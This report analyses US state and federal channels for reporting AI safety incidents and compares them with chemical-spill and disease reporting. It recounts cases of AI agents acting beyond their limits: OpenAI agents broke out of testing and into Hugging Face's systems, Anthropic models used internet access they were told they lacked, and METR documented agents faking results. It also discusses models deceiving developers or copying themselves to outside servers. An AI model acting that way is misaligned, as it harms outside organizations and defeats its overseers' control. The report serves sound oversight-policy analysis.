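OpenAI's answer to Congress is consistent with its statement to Bloomberg, since a company can talk to the FBI and decline to discuss it. Investigators often prefer witnesses to keep quiet, and OpenAI was facing legal inquiries by then. Still, 29 members of Congress had asked the company whether it had shared information with law enforcement or government agencies, and Casar listed that question among those OpenAI had not answered.

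The technical report is no more helpful on this point. OpenAI describes working with Hugging Face, the maker of the flawed software, the security firm CrowdStrike, and the outside investigators, but does not mention a government body. Its plan for future incidents would clarify who decides on "affected-party notifications" but does not mention notifying governments. Wijk and colleagues could not supply the missing information because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's investigation and response.

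Neither OpenAI nor Casar describes anything a federal agency did with the information. An agency might have opened a criminal investigation and kept it secret. It is equally possible that officials read a summary, decided the danger had passed and took no further action.

### The attorneys general

State attorneys general used powers that did not depend on an incident report. In early August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, directed OpenAI to keep all material relating to the breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). City & State PA (2026) reported that this included records of how the company had discovered the incident. Those records would help establish when a reporting deadline might have started.

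The coalition seems to have been working from public accounts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office states in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. The research model was for internal use only, and the damage came before any release. The error hides that fact, which is the most important feature of the case for regulators. A short incident report could have corrected it, because SB 53 requires developers to indicate whether an incident involved internal use.

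Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August. Officials in Alabama and Iowa reached the company even though neither state has an incident-reporting law like California's.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened his own investigation of OpenAI by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Bonta already had some leverage over OpenAI because it had made binding security commitments to his office when it restructured in 2025. On 1 October he revealed that he had subpoenaed the company, Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*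 reports.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices and accuses the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (CalMatters, 2026) also describes a claim about missing safeguards. California can make these arguments whether or not the breach was a critical safety incident.

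A subpoena can obtain far more than the four items in an SB 53 report, but it is slow. Bonta's became public ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Subpoenas help establish fault, but a federal responder trying to contain a model would need the facts within hours. SB 53's sharing provision covers incident reports and employee reports but not subpoenaed evidence, so Bonta would need to use another law to pass that evidence to a federal agency.

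### Anthropic, Meta and other disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. An outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, and the models found and used it although their instructions said they had no access. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had broken out. Guru said that no customer data was affected and that Anthropic was, for now, running only tests without open internet access.

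These cases are harder to fit into the deception category than OpenAI's. The model had received false information about its surroundings, and nothing Guru described suggested that it had misled Anthropic. No one reported an injury. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the three companies' incidents triggered California's law.

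Anthropic's review shows an advantage of public disclosure over a confidential report. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES, Anthropic would have had no reason to search its logs unless the state had warned other developers. SB 53 does not require the state to give such a warning or developers to search for past incidents.

Guru said that Anthropic had notified the affected organizations and its partners, but she did not mention a government agency. She had just described a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that misused the company's model in 2025, and said Anthropic had worked with the authorities on that case. The difference may simply reflect the brevity of her testimony. It could also mean that companies know to report human attackers to the authorities but have no established practice for reporting attacks by their own models.

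Other incidents came to light through testers and journalists. According to the Casar letter, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August that agents using GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts during its tests. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not previously disclosed.

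A report to the state would be a slow way to warn the victims of incidents like these. Suppose a model under test sends a false tip to a police department outside California. Even if SB 53 made this reportable, the developer would have to tell only Cal OES, and the law's list of permitted recipients for the report does not include police in another state. Cal OES might have to send the report to the FBI and ask it to call the department. The developer could warn the department faster by calling it directly, but it would first have to notice what its model had done.

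### Why the relay remains untested

No mandatory report of a critical safety incident is publicly known to have reached a federal agency through a state office, so the 2026 cases give no direct evidence of how quickly Cal OES would review an urgent report, which agency it would call or whether that agency would act. The cases do show problems earlier in the process. Companies noticed incidents late, and the law probably did not require them to report what they found.

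Nobody is known to have used the relay, so the incidents are not evidence that it failed. OpenAI's contact with the authorities doesn't show that a relay is unnecessary either, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and OpenAI could not have expected the matter to stay private for long. A developer whose model escaped without a visible victim would face much less pressure to disclose the escape.

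The known cases are also a biased sample, because the public hears mainly about incidents that companies choose to disclose or that outsiders notice. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the research group METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Many may have been minor, and nobody outside the companies can say how many others there were.

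Cal OES could also have received and forwarded a report in secret. Its first annual report may reveal whether developers have filed any, but the number filed would not show whether state officials had alerted federal officials.

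## Routes to federal agencies that do not pass through a state

A federal agency could also hear about an AI incident from the victim, the developer, or one of the developer's employees. California law protects some of these employees if they go to a federal authority. Congress has passed one law that will require many victims to report, but the rule that puts this 2022 cybersecurity law into effect was still unfinished in late 2026. Most of the other routes depend on what companies choose to do.

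### The federal law on cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires the organizations it covers to report their own incidents to CISA. They must report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. They do not have to know who attacked them, so a hospital would report a break-in by an escaped AI model just as it would report one by a criminal gang. An incident can qualify without injuring anyone if it causes a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system, or seriously affects the safety of operations.

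If CISA suspects that an organization has failed to report, it can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the case to the Justice Department, which can sue. The act sets no fixed fine like those in the state AI laws. To encourage candor, it exempts reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act and bars regulators from acting against a company based on its report alone.

CIRCIA also requires CISA to make each report available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it, whereas California leaves such sharing to an official's discretion. An agency that receives a report of a cyber incident first must send it to CISA, also within 24 hours. The President, or someone the President designates, decides which agencies are appropriate. The FBI is an obvious choice, but CAISI, which tests AI models and has no role in ordinary hacking cases, could easily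 be left out.

A company does not have to report to CISA if another law, regulation or contract already requires it to send substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar time. The exception applies only if CISA has an agreement with that agency to share the reports. It does not cover reports to states, so a developer that had told Cal OES about an intrusion would still have to tell CISA.

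Federal contracts are the most likely source of such overlapping duties. Defense contractors already have 72 hours to report certain cyber incidents to the Pentagon. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that forthcoming rules will set the same deadline for contractors that hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. An AI developer that works for the government could be subject to these rules, but it would have to report only if the incident affected the protected information.

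CIRCIA's reporting duties do not yet bind private companies. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 but missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. The final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still awaiting approval on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

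The law firm Wiley says in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the White House has cleared many final rules within a few weeks, but that nobody outside government knows how much CISA changed the incident reporting rule. Companies had asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

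### Whether CIRCIA would cover Hugging Face and OpenAI

Congress left CISA to define who must report. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover an organization in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors if it is too big to count as a small business in its industry or meets a separate test for its sector. AI is not one of the sectors, but information technology is, and CISA proposed to read the sectors broadly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are far above the size limit. Unless CISA has narrowed the rule a great deal, it will cover the largest AI developers.

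Hugging Face is a closer case. It is probably above the small-business limit for software and hosting companies, which is in the tens of millions of dollars in annual receipts, but as a private company it does not have to publish its revenue. The July breach would also have to count as substantial, which seems likely because OpenAI's agents took credentials, private code and some data.

If the rule had been in force and Hugging Face had recognized the intrusion on 13 July, the last day of the intrusion, its report would have been due on 16 July, and other federal agencies would have had it by 17 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Hugging Face announced the breach publicly on 16 July, so the report would have gained little time, but it could have given investigators more detail, including the technical trace that pointed to OpenAI. The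 rule would also have required a report from a victim that preferred not to disclose the breach publicly.

CIRCIA would have required less of OpenAI. The act requires a company to report incidents that affect its own systems, so it would not have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into somebody else's. OpenAI might have had to report what the agents did inside its own network, where they took over an internal service. The act exempts intrusions made in good faith at the system owner's request, such as those by hired security testers, but that exemption fits this case badly because OpenAI had not asked the agents to attack its network. However, the company took the service offline and could have argued that the loss was too small to be substantial.

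For many other victims, the duty to report would depend on their size. The 2024 proposal would cover water systems that serve more than 3,300 people and hospitals with at least 100 beds. If an escaped model got into the controls of a large water plant, the utility would have to tell CISA even if nobody had fallen ill, while the developer might have no duty to report under any of the state laws. A small clinic would probably be exempt, so if a model disrupted its computers without hurting a patient, it may be that neither the clinic nor the developer would have to tell anyone.

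CISA would also have to recognize that an AI system was involved. On 9 November it introduced a more detailed reporting form, which asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, according to Mascellino. A victim could describe an escaped agent's actions in those terms without knowing that the intruder was a model. CISA hopes the extra detail will help it connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated. This could help if one model attacked several organizations and each saw only part of the attack.

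### Executive Order 14409

The federal government's main program for frontier models concerns what they can do before release. President Trump established it in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening section. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, officials had to design two things:

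- a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which models are "covered";
- a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners.

The order does not authorize a mandatory license or permit. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that it also does not take up a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models, an idea the administration had raised about six months earlier.

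On these terms, the framework is a poor way to learn about models that companies use only internally, because the access period is tied to a release. OpenAI's unreleased research model, which did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, would not have had an access period. A developer could still volunteer a model earlier. The framework also determines coverage by hacking ability, rather than by the computing power used in training as the states do, so it could leave out a model that deceives its developer but is only a mediocre hacker.

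The finished framework might go further than the order. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials completed it in August, but that the White House had no plans to publish it and only selected companies knew the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was unclear even which models the framework covered. It could contain an unpublished clause on incidents, but a state official could not rely on that when deciding whether the federal government already knows about an incident.

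Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether the government will use its early access to extract concessions from developers. If so, companies may tell officials more than the order asks, to stay on good terms with the people reviewing their next model. This route would probably work best shortly before a release.

The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. It coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. If an escaped model exploited an unknown flaw, the clearinghouse might receive a description of it, but the clearinghouse's stated tasks do not require the developer to report that the model had found it.

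### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, which Trump called morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The auditors report to the committee, so problems would be reported upward within the company, and the accord does not require anyone to report them to the government.

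Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It told AI companies to report rogue behavior by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

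This is the closest the federal government has come to asking developers for incident reports directly. "Rogue behavior" is also much broader than "critical safety incident", and in ordinary English it includes an escape that hurts nobody. But no federal statute requires a company to comply. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies' later commitments, which include dates for forming safety teams, hiring auditors and adopting internal standards. The latest date is 31 January 2027. None of the listed commitments is to notify the government of an incident.

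The request may still have some effect, because the government has other ways to hurt a company that ignores it. It has already used export controls against Anthropic, and most frontier developers want federal contracts. A company deciding whether to report a serious escape would have to consider how the White House would react if it found out later. The pressure to report is much weaker for a minor escape that nobody else is likely to discover.

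### Agreements with CAISI

CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with five companies give the government its most regular technical contact with developers. CAISI's predecessor announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It said they would give it access to major new models before and after public release and provide for joint research on risks. The announcement did not mention incident reports, but CAISI and the companies have not published the agreements, so they may include a clause on reporting incidents.

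These contacts could matter even without such a clause. An OpenAI engineer who discovers that a model has escaped knows whom to call at CAISI, and the person who answers may already have tested a version of that model.

It is less certain what CAISI would then do with the news. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently had the center's staff start reporting to it informally, and gives the center's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This arrangement might get an urgent warning to senior officials faster. It might also mean that the White House hears first and decides whether to tell CISA or the FBI, which would recreate inside the federal government the problem of reports going to a state first. CIRCIA's 24-hour rule would require CAISI to pass on a company's report of a cyber incident, but not a report that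 a model had misbehaved without attacking a computer.

### What companies have promised in writing

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House in writing that they would share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They did not set a deadline or name an agency that would receive the information.

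The companies' own safety policies are more specific about the trigger:

- **Anthropic** promised, in the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to notify a relevant part of the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's baseline.
- **Google DeepMind**, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, aimed to share information with appropriate authorities if a model reached a dangerous capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.
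- **xAI**, in its August 2025 risk management framework, included contacting law enforcement among its possible responses to an imminent threat of serious harm, including loss of control.

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's promises concern what a model can do. A company could keep both promises and never report an escape if the model involved was no more capable than ones it had already assessed. xAI's policy is closer to incident reporting, but it applies only when the company expects serious harm.

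Companies can revise these policies, and no federal law requires them to do what the policies say. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring a large frontier developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. If a developer's framework said "we will tell CISA within 24 hours of losing control of a model", California could therefore enforce that promise. The possibility of a penalty may also give the developer's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with weaker wording such as "may" or "aim to".

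### Calling the FBI or CISA

Anyone can call the FBI or report to CISA at any time. This is the fastest route and the only one that developers, victims and bystanders can all use. It is almost always voluntary. The main exception is California's 24-hour rule and the rules modeled on it, which a developer could satisfy by calling the FBI.

A victim has good reasons to call the FBI, since it wants help and has probably done nothing wrong. A developer has more reason to hesitate, because its model may have broken into another company's network, and the FBI investigates such break-ins. Computer crime laws generally require intent, so a developer that really had lost control of its model might have little to fear from prosecutors, but its lawyers would also want time to consider civil suits. OpenAI said it contacted law enforcement in July 2026, when the victim had already announced the attack.

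Legal protections make it easier for companies to contact federal agencies directly. CISA can shield voluntary reports from public disclosure under a program for critical infrastructure information, Mascellino notes. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, such as an intruder's internet addresses. Congress has not settled the law's long-term future, and associations of infrastructure operators urged lawmakers in November 2026 to renew it for ten years, according to Geller (2026), in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. Even if Congress renews it, the law may not protect companies that share a description of how a model deceived its developer.

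### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers also warn one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, threats such as unauthorized access, and capabilities of concern.

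In 2026, Anthropic searched its own test logs only after OpenAI's public announcement. A private message through the Forum could have prompted that search earlier. But the agreement is between companies, so a federal agency would learn of the incident only if a member told it. A company might hesitate to report a competitor's confidential disclosure for fear that members would stop sharing information.

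| Route | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Covered victims | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA | Yes, once the final rule takes effect |
| Contractor rules | Federal contractors | Incident affecting protected government information | 72 hours | The government customer | Yes for defense contractors; wider rules pending |
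| Executive Order 14409 | Participating developers | Planned release of a model with advanced hacking ability | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal reviewers | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | AI companies | Rogue behavior by a model | None set by law | The task force | No |
| CAISI agreements | Five developers | Model testing | None published | CAISI | Voluntary agreements |
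| Company policies | The developer | Usually a dangerous capability or imminent threat | Usually none | Usually the company's choice | Only through state law |
| Direct call | Anyone | Anything | None, apart from California's 24-hour rule and its copies | FBI or CISA | Rarely |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Flaws, threats and capabilities of concern | None published | Other members | Between members only |

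### Which incidents would still go unreported

CIRCIA will fill some of the largest gaps in the state laws once it is in force. The states require the theft of a model's weights to be reported only if it results in death or injury. Under CIRCIA, the theft alone would probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, and a covered developer would have three days to report it to CISA. CIRCIA would probably also require a report of an AI-driven intrusion at a bank, hospital or utility that costs less than $1 billion and hurts nobody.

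The state laws cover some events that CIRCIA does not. If terrorists used a model's help to make a pathogen and killed 60 people, the developer would have to report to the states, but there may have been no cyber incident for anyone to report to CISA. The same would be true if a loss of control injured someone without compromising a computer system.

It is less clear whether CIRCIA covers a model that copies itself to rented servers. Its weights have left the company, which looks like a loss of confidentiality whether a thief or the model moved them. But the developer could argue that nobody else has read the weights, and that CIRCIA is about intruders, whereas this was its own software running on an account it may have been paying for. CISA could settle the question in guidance, but until it does, a company could use this argument to justify not reporting.

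Neither system would cover most escapes that stay inside one company. Suppose agents break out of a test environment, take over an internal server for a few hours and do no lasting damage. Nobody is hurt, no outside organization is a victim, and the loss is too small to be substantial under CIRCIA. The states would not require a report either, unless the episode met their test for deception. A federal agency would hear of it only if the company answered the task force's request or an employee called. OpenAI's agents did much the same thing in early July 2026, about a week before they broke into Hugging Face.

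## How chemical spills and infectious diseases are reported to both levels of government

A company whose California factory spills a dangerous amount of a toxic chemical must immediately telephone both the federal government and the state, even if nobody is hurt. A doctor in the state who diagnoses measles has to tell only a health department, and state officials then choose whether to tell the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Disease reporting is the closest established counterpart to the state-first channel for AI, and states have been doing it for more than a century.

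### Parallel calls after a spill

The federal Superfund law (*42 U.S.C. § 9603*) requires the person in charge of a site or ship to "immediately notify" the National Response Center on learning that more than a set quantity of a hazardous substance has escaped. Coast Guard staff answer the Center's telephone day and night. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *National Response Center* describes the Center as the designated federal contact for oil, chemical, radiological and biological discharges. One call satisfies several federal laws, according to EPA's *Who must be notified of a release under CERCLA?*. A caller who cannot get through may report to another federal official, who must promptly pass the report to the Center.

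Cal OES's *Spill Release Reporting* explains that California also requires the company to contact the State Warning Center, which is part of Cal OES, and either 911 or the local agency that oversees hazardous materials. The Warning Center operates around the clock, and its duties include alerting "all levels of government", according to the California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's *Building Resilience* (2023). Cal OES, which also receives AI reports, therefore already has staff on duty at all hours to pass on urgent news. They work in a different branch from Cal-CSIC, which was still writing its procedures for extreme AI incidents in August 2026.

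The state and federal calls also back each other up. The National Response Center "shall convey" each notification to all appropriate government agencies, including the governor of any affected state, so California should still hear about the spill if the company calls only the federal number. This relay is mandatory, much like the one CIRCIA will require of CISA, whereas SB 53 allows but does not require the state to pass reports to the federal government.

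The duty to report a spill applies whether or not anyone has been hurt. California also requires a call about a "threatened release". A draft of the state's rules, Cal OES's *Release Reporting Proposed Regulations* (2021), defined a significant release as one that poses an "imminent actual or potential hazard". A cracked tank that seemed about to fail would plausibly qualify before it leaked.

Some spills still go unreported. The Superfund duty does not apply to amounts below the set quantity. Under *42 USC 11004*, a separate federal duty to alert state and local emergency planners does not apply if the spill exposes only people on the site. That exemption somewhat resembles the gap in AI reporting for escapes that stay inside one company.

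A person in charge who knowingly fails to notify the federal government of a reportable release can go to prison for up to three years, or five for a repeat offense, according to EPA's *Failure to Notify of Release*. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties.

### One leak from the first call to the federal response

Suppose a valve fails at 3 a.m. at an inland chemical plant in California and releases more than the reportable quantity of a toxic gas.

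1. The shift supervisor calls 911, the State Warning Center and the National Response Center. The supervisor does not wait to find out why the valve failed.
2. The federal duty officer works through a standard form with the caller. EPA's *What Information is Needed When Reporting an Oil Spill* lists the caller's name, location and telephone number, and the name and address of the responsible party, among the items to provide. The officer also collects what is known about the size and nature of the release.
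3. The officer passes the report to the On-Scene Coordinator, a federal official whom the government has already assigned to that area. For an inland plant, this would be someone from the EPA. On the coast, it would usually be a Coast Guard officer.
4. Local firefighters have probably arrived by now. Cal OES's *Hazardous Materials Tool Kit* (2014) expects local government to respond first to most such emergencies and to have a place in the joint command.
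5. The coordinator finds out what the company and the state and local responders are doing, then decides whether they need federal help. If they do, the coordinator can bring in the wider National Response System. If not, the coordinator monitors the cleanup, according to *How to Report*, an EPA page archived in 2008.
6. The company sends a detailed written account as soon as it can.

Statutes and agency guidance describe how the system should work, but they do not show how quickly an average call reaches a coordinator. Still, as designed, the system does not require a state official to judge whether the federal government should know about the leak, a decision on which AI reporting depends. The federal coordinator already knows about the leak and only has to decide what to do.

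### How disease reports reach the CDC

State or local law requires doctors, hospitals and laboratories to report certain diseases to a health department. The health department then removes names and sends the case reports to the CDC. The CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* describes reporting to the CDC as voluntary.

No federal law requires doctors to report these diseases, so each state keeps its own list. Some states do not send the CDC any cases of coccidioidomycosis (valley fever), a fungal infection, because doctors there don't have to report it, according to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*.

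Even so, every state health department takes part, along with those of New York City, Washington, DC, five territories and three Pacific island nations. They have agreed in advance on what to send. A disease control worker at a government health agency proposes a disease and a case definition, specialists review the proposal, and members of the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists vote on it at their annual meeting. The national list now has about 120 conditions, according to CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System* (2025). The CDC's system rejects any case message that lacks one of 12 standard items. The CDC also funds disease surveillance at all 60 health departments, which gives them a practical reason to cooperate.

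States have sorted diseases by urgency since at least 1912, when they agreed to report five by telegraph and ten by monthly letter. The current protocol, published by the CDC (2026), has three levels:

| Level | What the state should do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely urgent | Call the CDC's Emergency Operations Center within 4 hours | Smallpox, most foodborne botulism, suspected deliberate release of plague |
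| Urgent | Call the same center within 24 hours | Measles, polio, human rabies |
| Routine | Send the case electronically in the next reporting cycle | Lyme disease, salmonellosis |

The reporting deadline can depend on the circumstances as well as the disease. A state should telephone within four hours about an anthrax case from an unknown source, but it has 24 hours if the case was naturally acquired and is responding to treatment. For foodborne botulism, the state should call before it has classified the case as confirmed or probable. An AI developer deciding whether its model's deception is reportable has no comparable instruction to call first and classify the incident later.

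### How long disease reports take

*Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases* (Jajosky and Groseclose, 2004) measured how quickly cases of seven diseases reached the national system from 1999 to 2001. The median delay from the start of illness ranged from 12 days for meningococcal disease to 40 days for whooping cough. Meningococcal disease can develop about four days after infection, so people infected by a patient could have fallen ill before the CDC received a typical report. States reported only 23% of meningococcal cases within four days of the first symptoms.

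Some of this delay occurred before any official knew about the case. For a smaller group of cases, the researchers could count from the first report to a local health agency, which comes much closer to measuring the relay. The median delay was still 9 days for shigellosis, a bacterial infection of the gut, and 26 days for cryptosporidiosis, a parasitic one. Delays also varied widely by state. For meningococcal cases dated from the laboratory result, the median was 2 days in one state and 117 in another. Jajosky and Groseclose concluded that, for most of the diseases they studied, the delays limited the system's usefulness for detecting and responding to multistate outbreaks.

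These figures need some caution because the researchers excluded cases with a calculated delay of zero or less, which may have removed some of the fastest reports. They also studied only routine electronic reporting, which would not capture an urgent telephone call. The data are 25 years old, and health departments now send about 90% of notifications automatically, according to the Federal Register (2026). But GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the CDC still uses statistical models to fill in data that are missing partly because reports arrive late.

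Doctors never report many of the cases they are supposed to report. *Completeness and timeliness of notifiable disease reporting* (Dixon, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined 9,034 cases of seven diseases known to the health department in Indianapolis between 2010 and 2012. Doctors and other care providers had reported 19.1% of them, while laboratories had reported 84.4%. Laboratory reports arrived an average of 2.2 days after the test result, compared with 10.5 days for providers. The true reporting rates were probably lower, because the researchers could count only cases the department knew about. *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) found that fewer than half of cases were reported for 49 of 53 diseases.

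A legal duty to report does not guarantee a report, and it is unclear whether AI developers would report more or less reliably than doctors. Thousands of busy doctors can forget a form, whereas the few frontier developers employ lawyers to keep track of such duties. But a developer may risk a lawsuit by reporting its own model's escape, while a doctor usually has little to lose by reporting a patient's salmonella.

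Better rules can speed up reporting. *Timeliness of infectious disease reporting, the Netherlands, 2003 to 2017* compares 144,066 notifications from three periods and credits a change in Dutch law with reducing reporting delay. Between the first period and the last, the median notification delay fell from two days to zero, and the median reporting delay from one day to zero. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as better software. Identifying the disease, however, still took a median of 23 days, down from 29. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that a shorter deadline for AI incidents would likewise do little if the company does not yet understand what its model did.

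### A disease that was not on the list

On 17 May 2022, health officials in Massachusetts told the CDC about a patient who turned out to have mpox, a viral disease then rare in the United States. Mpox was not on the national list of notifiable diseases, so states had no approved system for sending cases to the CDC. Massachusetts still knew which agency to contact, and that agency could confirm the diagnosis.

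Other states soon had mpox cases, and the CDC had to improvise. *Deployment of the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System* (Rainey, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a call center whose staff at first typed cases into a spreadsheet. The CDC then offered an online form that collected 223 pieces of information, and replaced it about a month later with one that collected 23. Staff had to match patient records from these routes to avoid counting anyone twice. The standard system began accepting mpox cases on 23 July, but by the end of January 2023 only 17 of the 54 health departments that had reported cases were using it.

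The improvised system still produced daily national counts and helped the government decide where to send scarce vaccine. Each area's share depended partly on how many cases it had reported, so states had an immediate reason to keep reporting.

This is encouraging for the state-first channel because it shows officials can relay something new without a finished procedure. But the CDC received an average of only 14 cases a day in the first weeks, and mpox spreads slowly enough that people had time to sort out a spreadsheet. Officials at Cal OES would have less time if a model were copying itself between servers. They would also have to work out which federal agency should fill the CDC's role.

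### Five points of comparison

| | Chemical spills | Infectious diseases | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release above a set quantity; in California, also a threatened release | A case that meets an agreed definition; sometimes before officials classify it | Actual harm in three of four categories; deception that shows greater catastrophic risk in the fourth |
| Clock | Immediately, to both levels of government | Set by state law for doctors and laboratories; then 4 hours, 24 hours or the next cycle for the state | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; no deadline for the state to pass a report on |
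| Named federal recipient | National Response Center | CDC | None |
| Common format | The Center's standard form | 12 required items in every electronic case message | Similar minimum contents, but no form shared by the states |
| Authority to respond | Federal coordinator assigned to the area, alongside state and local responders | State and local health departments, with help from the CDC | No federal agency has the assignment, and state offices can do little alone |

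The differences in what triggers a report would have mattered most in 2026. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Under a rule modeled on California's spill law, the team might have had to call the state and a federal agency the day it noticed. The staff would not have needed to wait for an injury, but they would have had to recognize the activity as a threat, and it is far from certain that they would have.

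California requires companies that generate hazardous waste to include in their reports the name and telephone number of the person reporting, the type and quantity of material, and any possible danger outside the site (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 22 § 66262.265*). SB 53's list of required items includes none of these or their obvious AI equivalents.

AI incident reports, like disease reports, go to the state before the federal government, but they lack the features that make this order tolerable for disease. A health department that receives a measles report can trace the patient's contacts and offer them vaccines that afternoon, whether or not it has called the CDC. It can also leave the patient's name out of its report to the CDC, which rarely needs it. An escaped AI model is more like a chemical spill in these respects, because Cal OES would need federal help much sooner and the FBI or CISA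 could do little without knowing which company to call.

Naming a federal recipient for reports does not guarantee that anyone will pay attention to them. Researchers who checked 82 CDC databases found that 46% had stopped receiving updates in 2025, most of them for more than six months, according to Scimex's *Under the Trump Administration, US health data collection is faltering*. The CDC maintains these databases for others to use, so the finding does not mean that its emergency staff ignore calls. But whether anyone in Washington seems to be using a report will influence how much effort state officials put into it.

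### Where the analogy breaks down

A chemical spill happens at a particular place, so the government can divide the country into areas, assign a coordinator to each and send the nearest fire engine. A model that has copied itself to outside servers may be in several countries at once, and its location may change during the first phone call. The government could still assign federal coordinators in advance, with one for each developer instead of each region. But a coordinator would have no scene to visit and might need help from a foreign government or a cloud company before doing anything.

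Specialists have tested and revised disease definitions for decades. A laboratory can usually confirm whether a patient has measles, but no laboratory test can establish that a model deceived its developer or that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The three state laws share a definition of an incident, but it is harder to change than the national disease list. State epidemiologists added mpox to that list 37 days after the Massachusetts call, while California's plan to widen its definition was still a proposal more than four months after OpenAI disclosed its breach.

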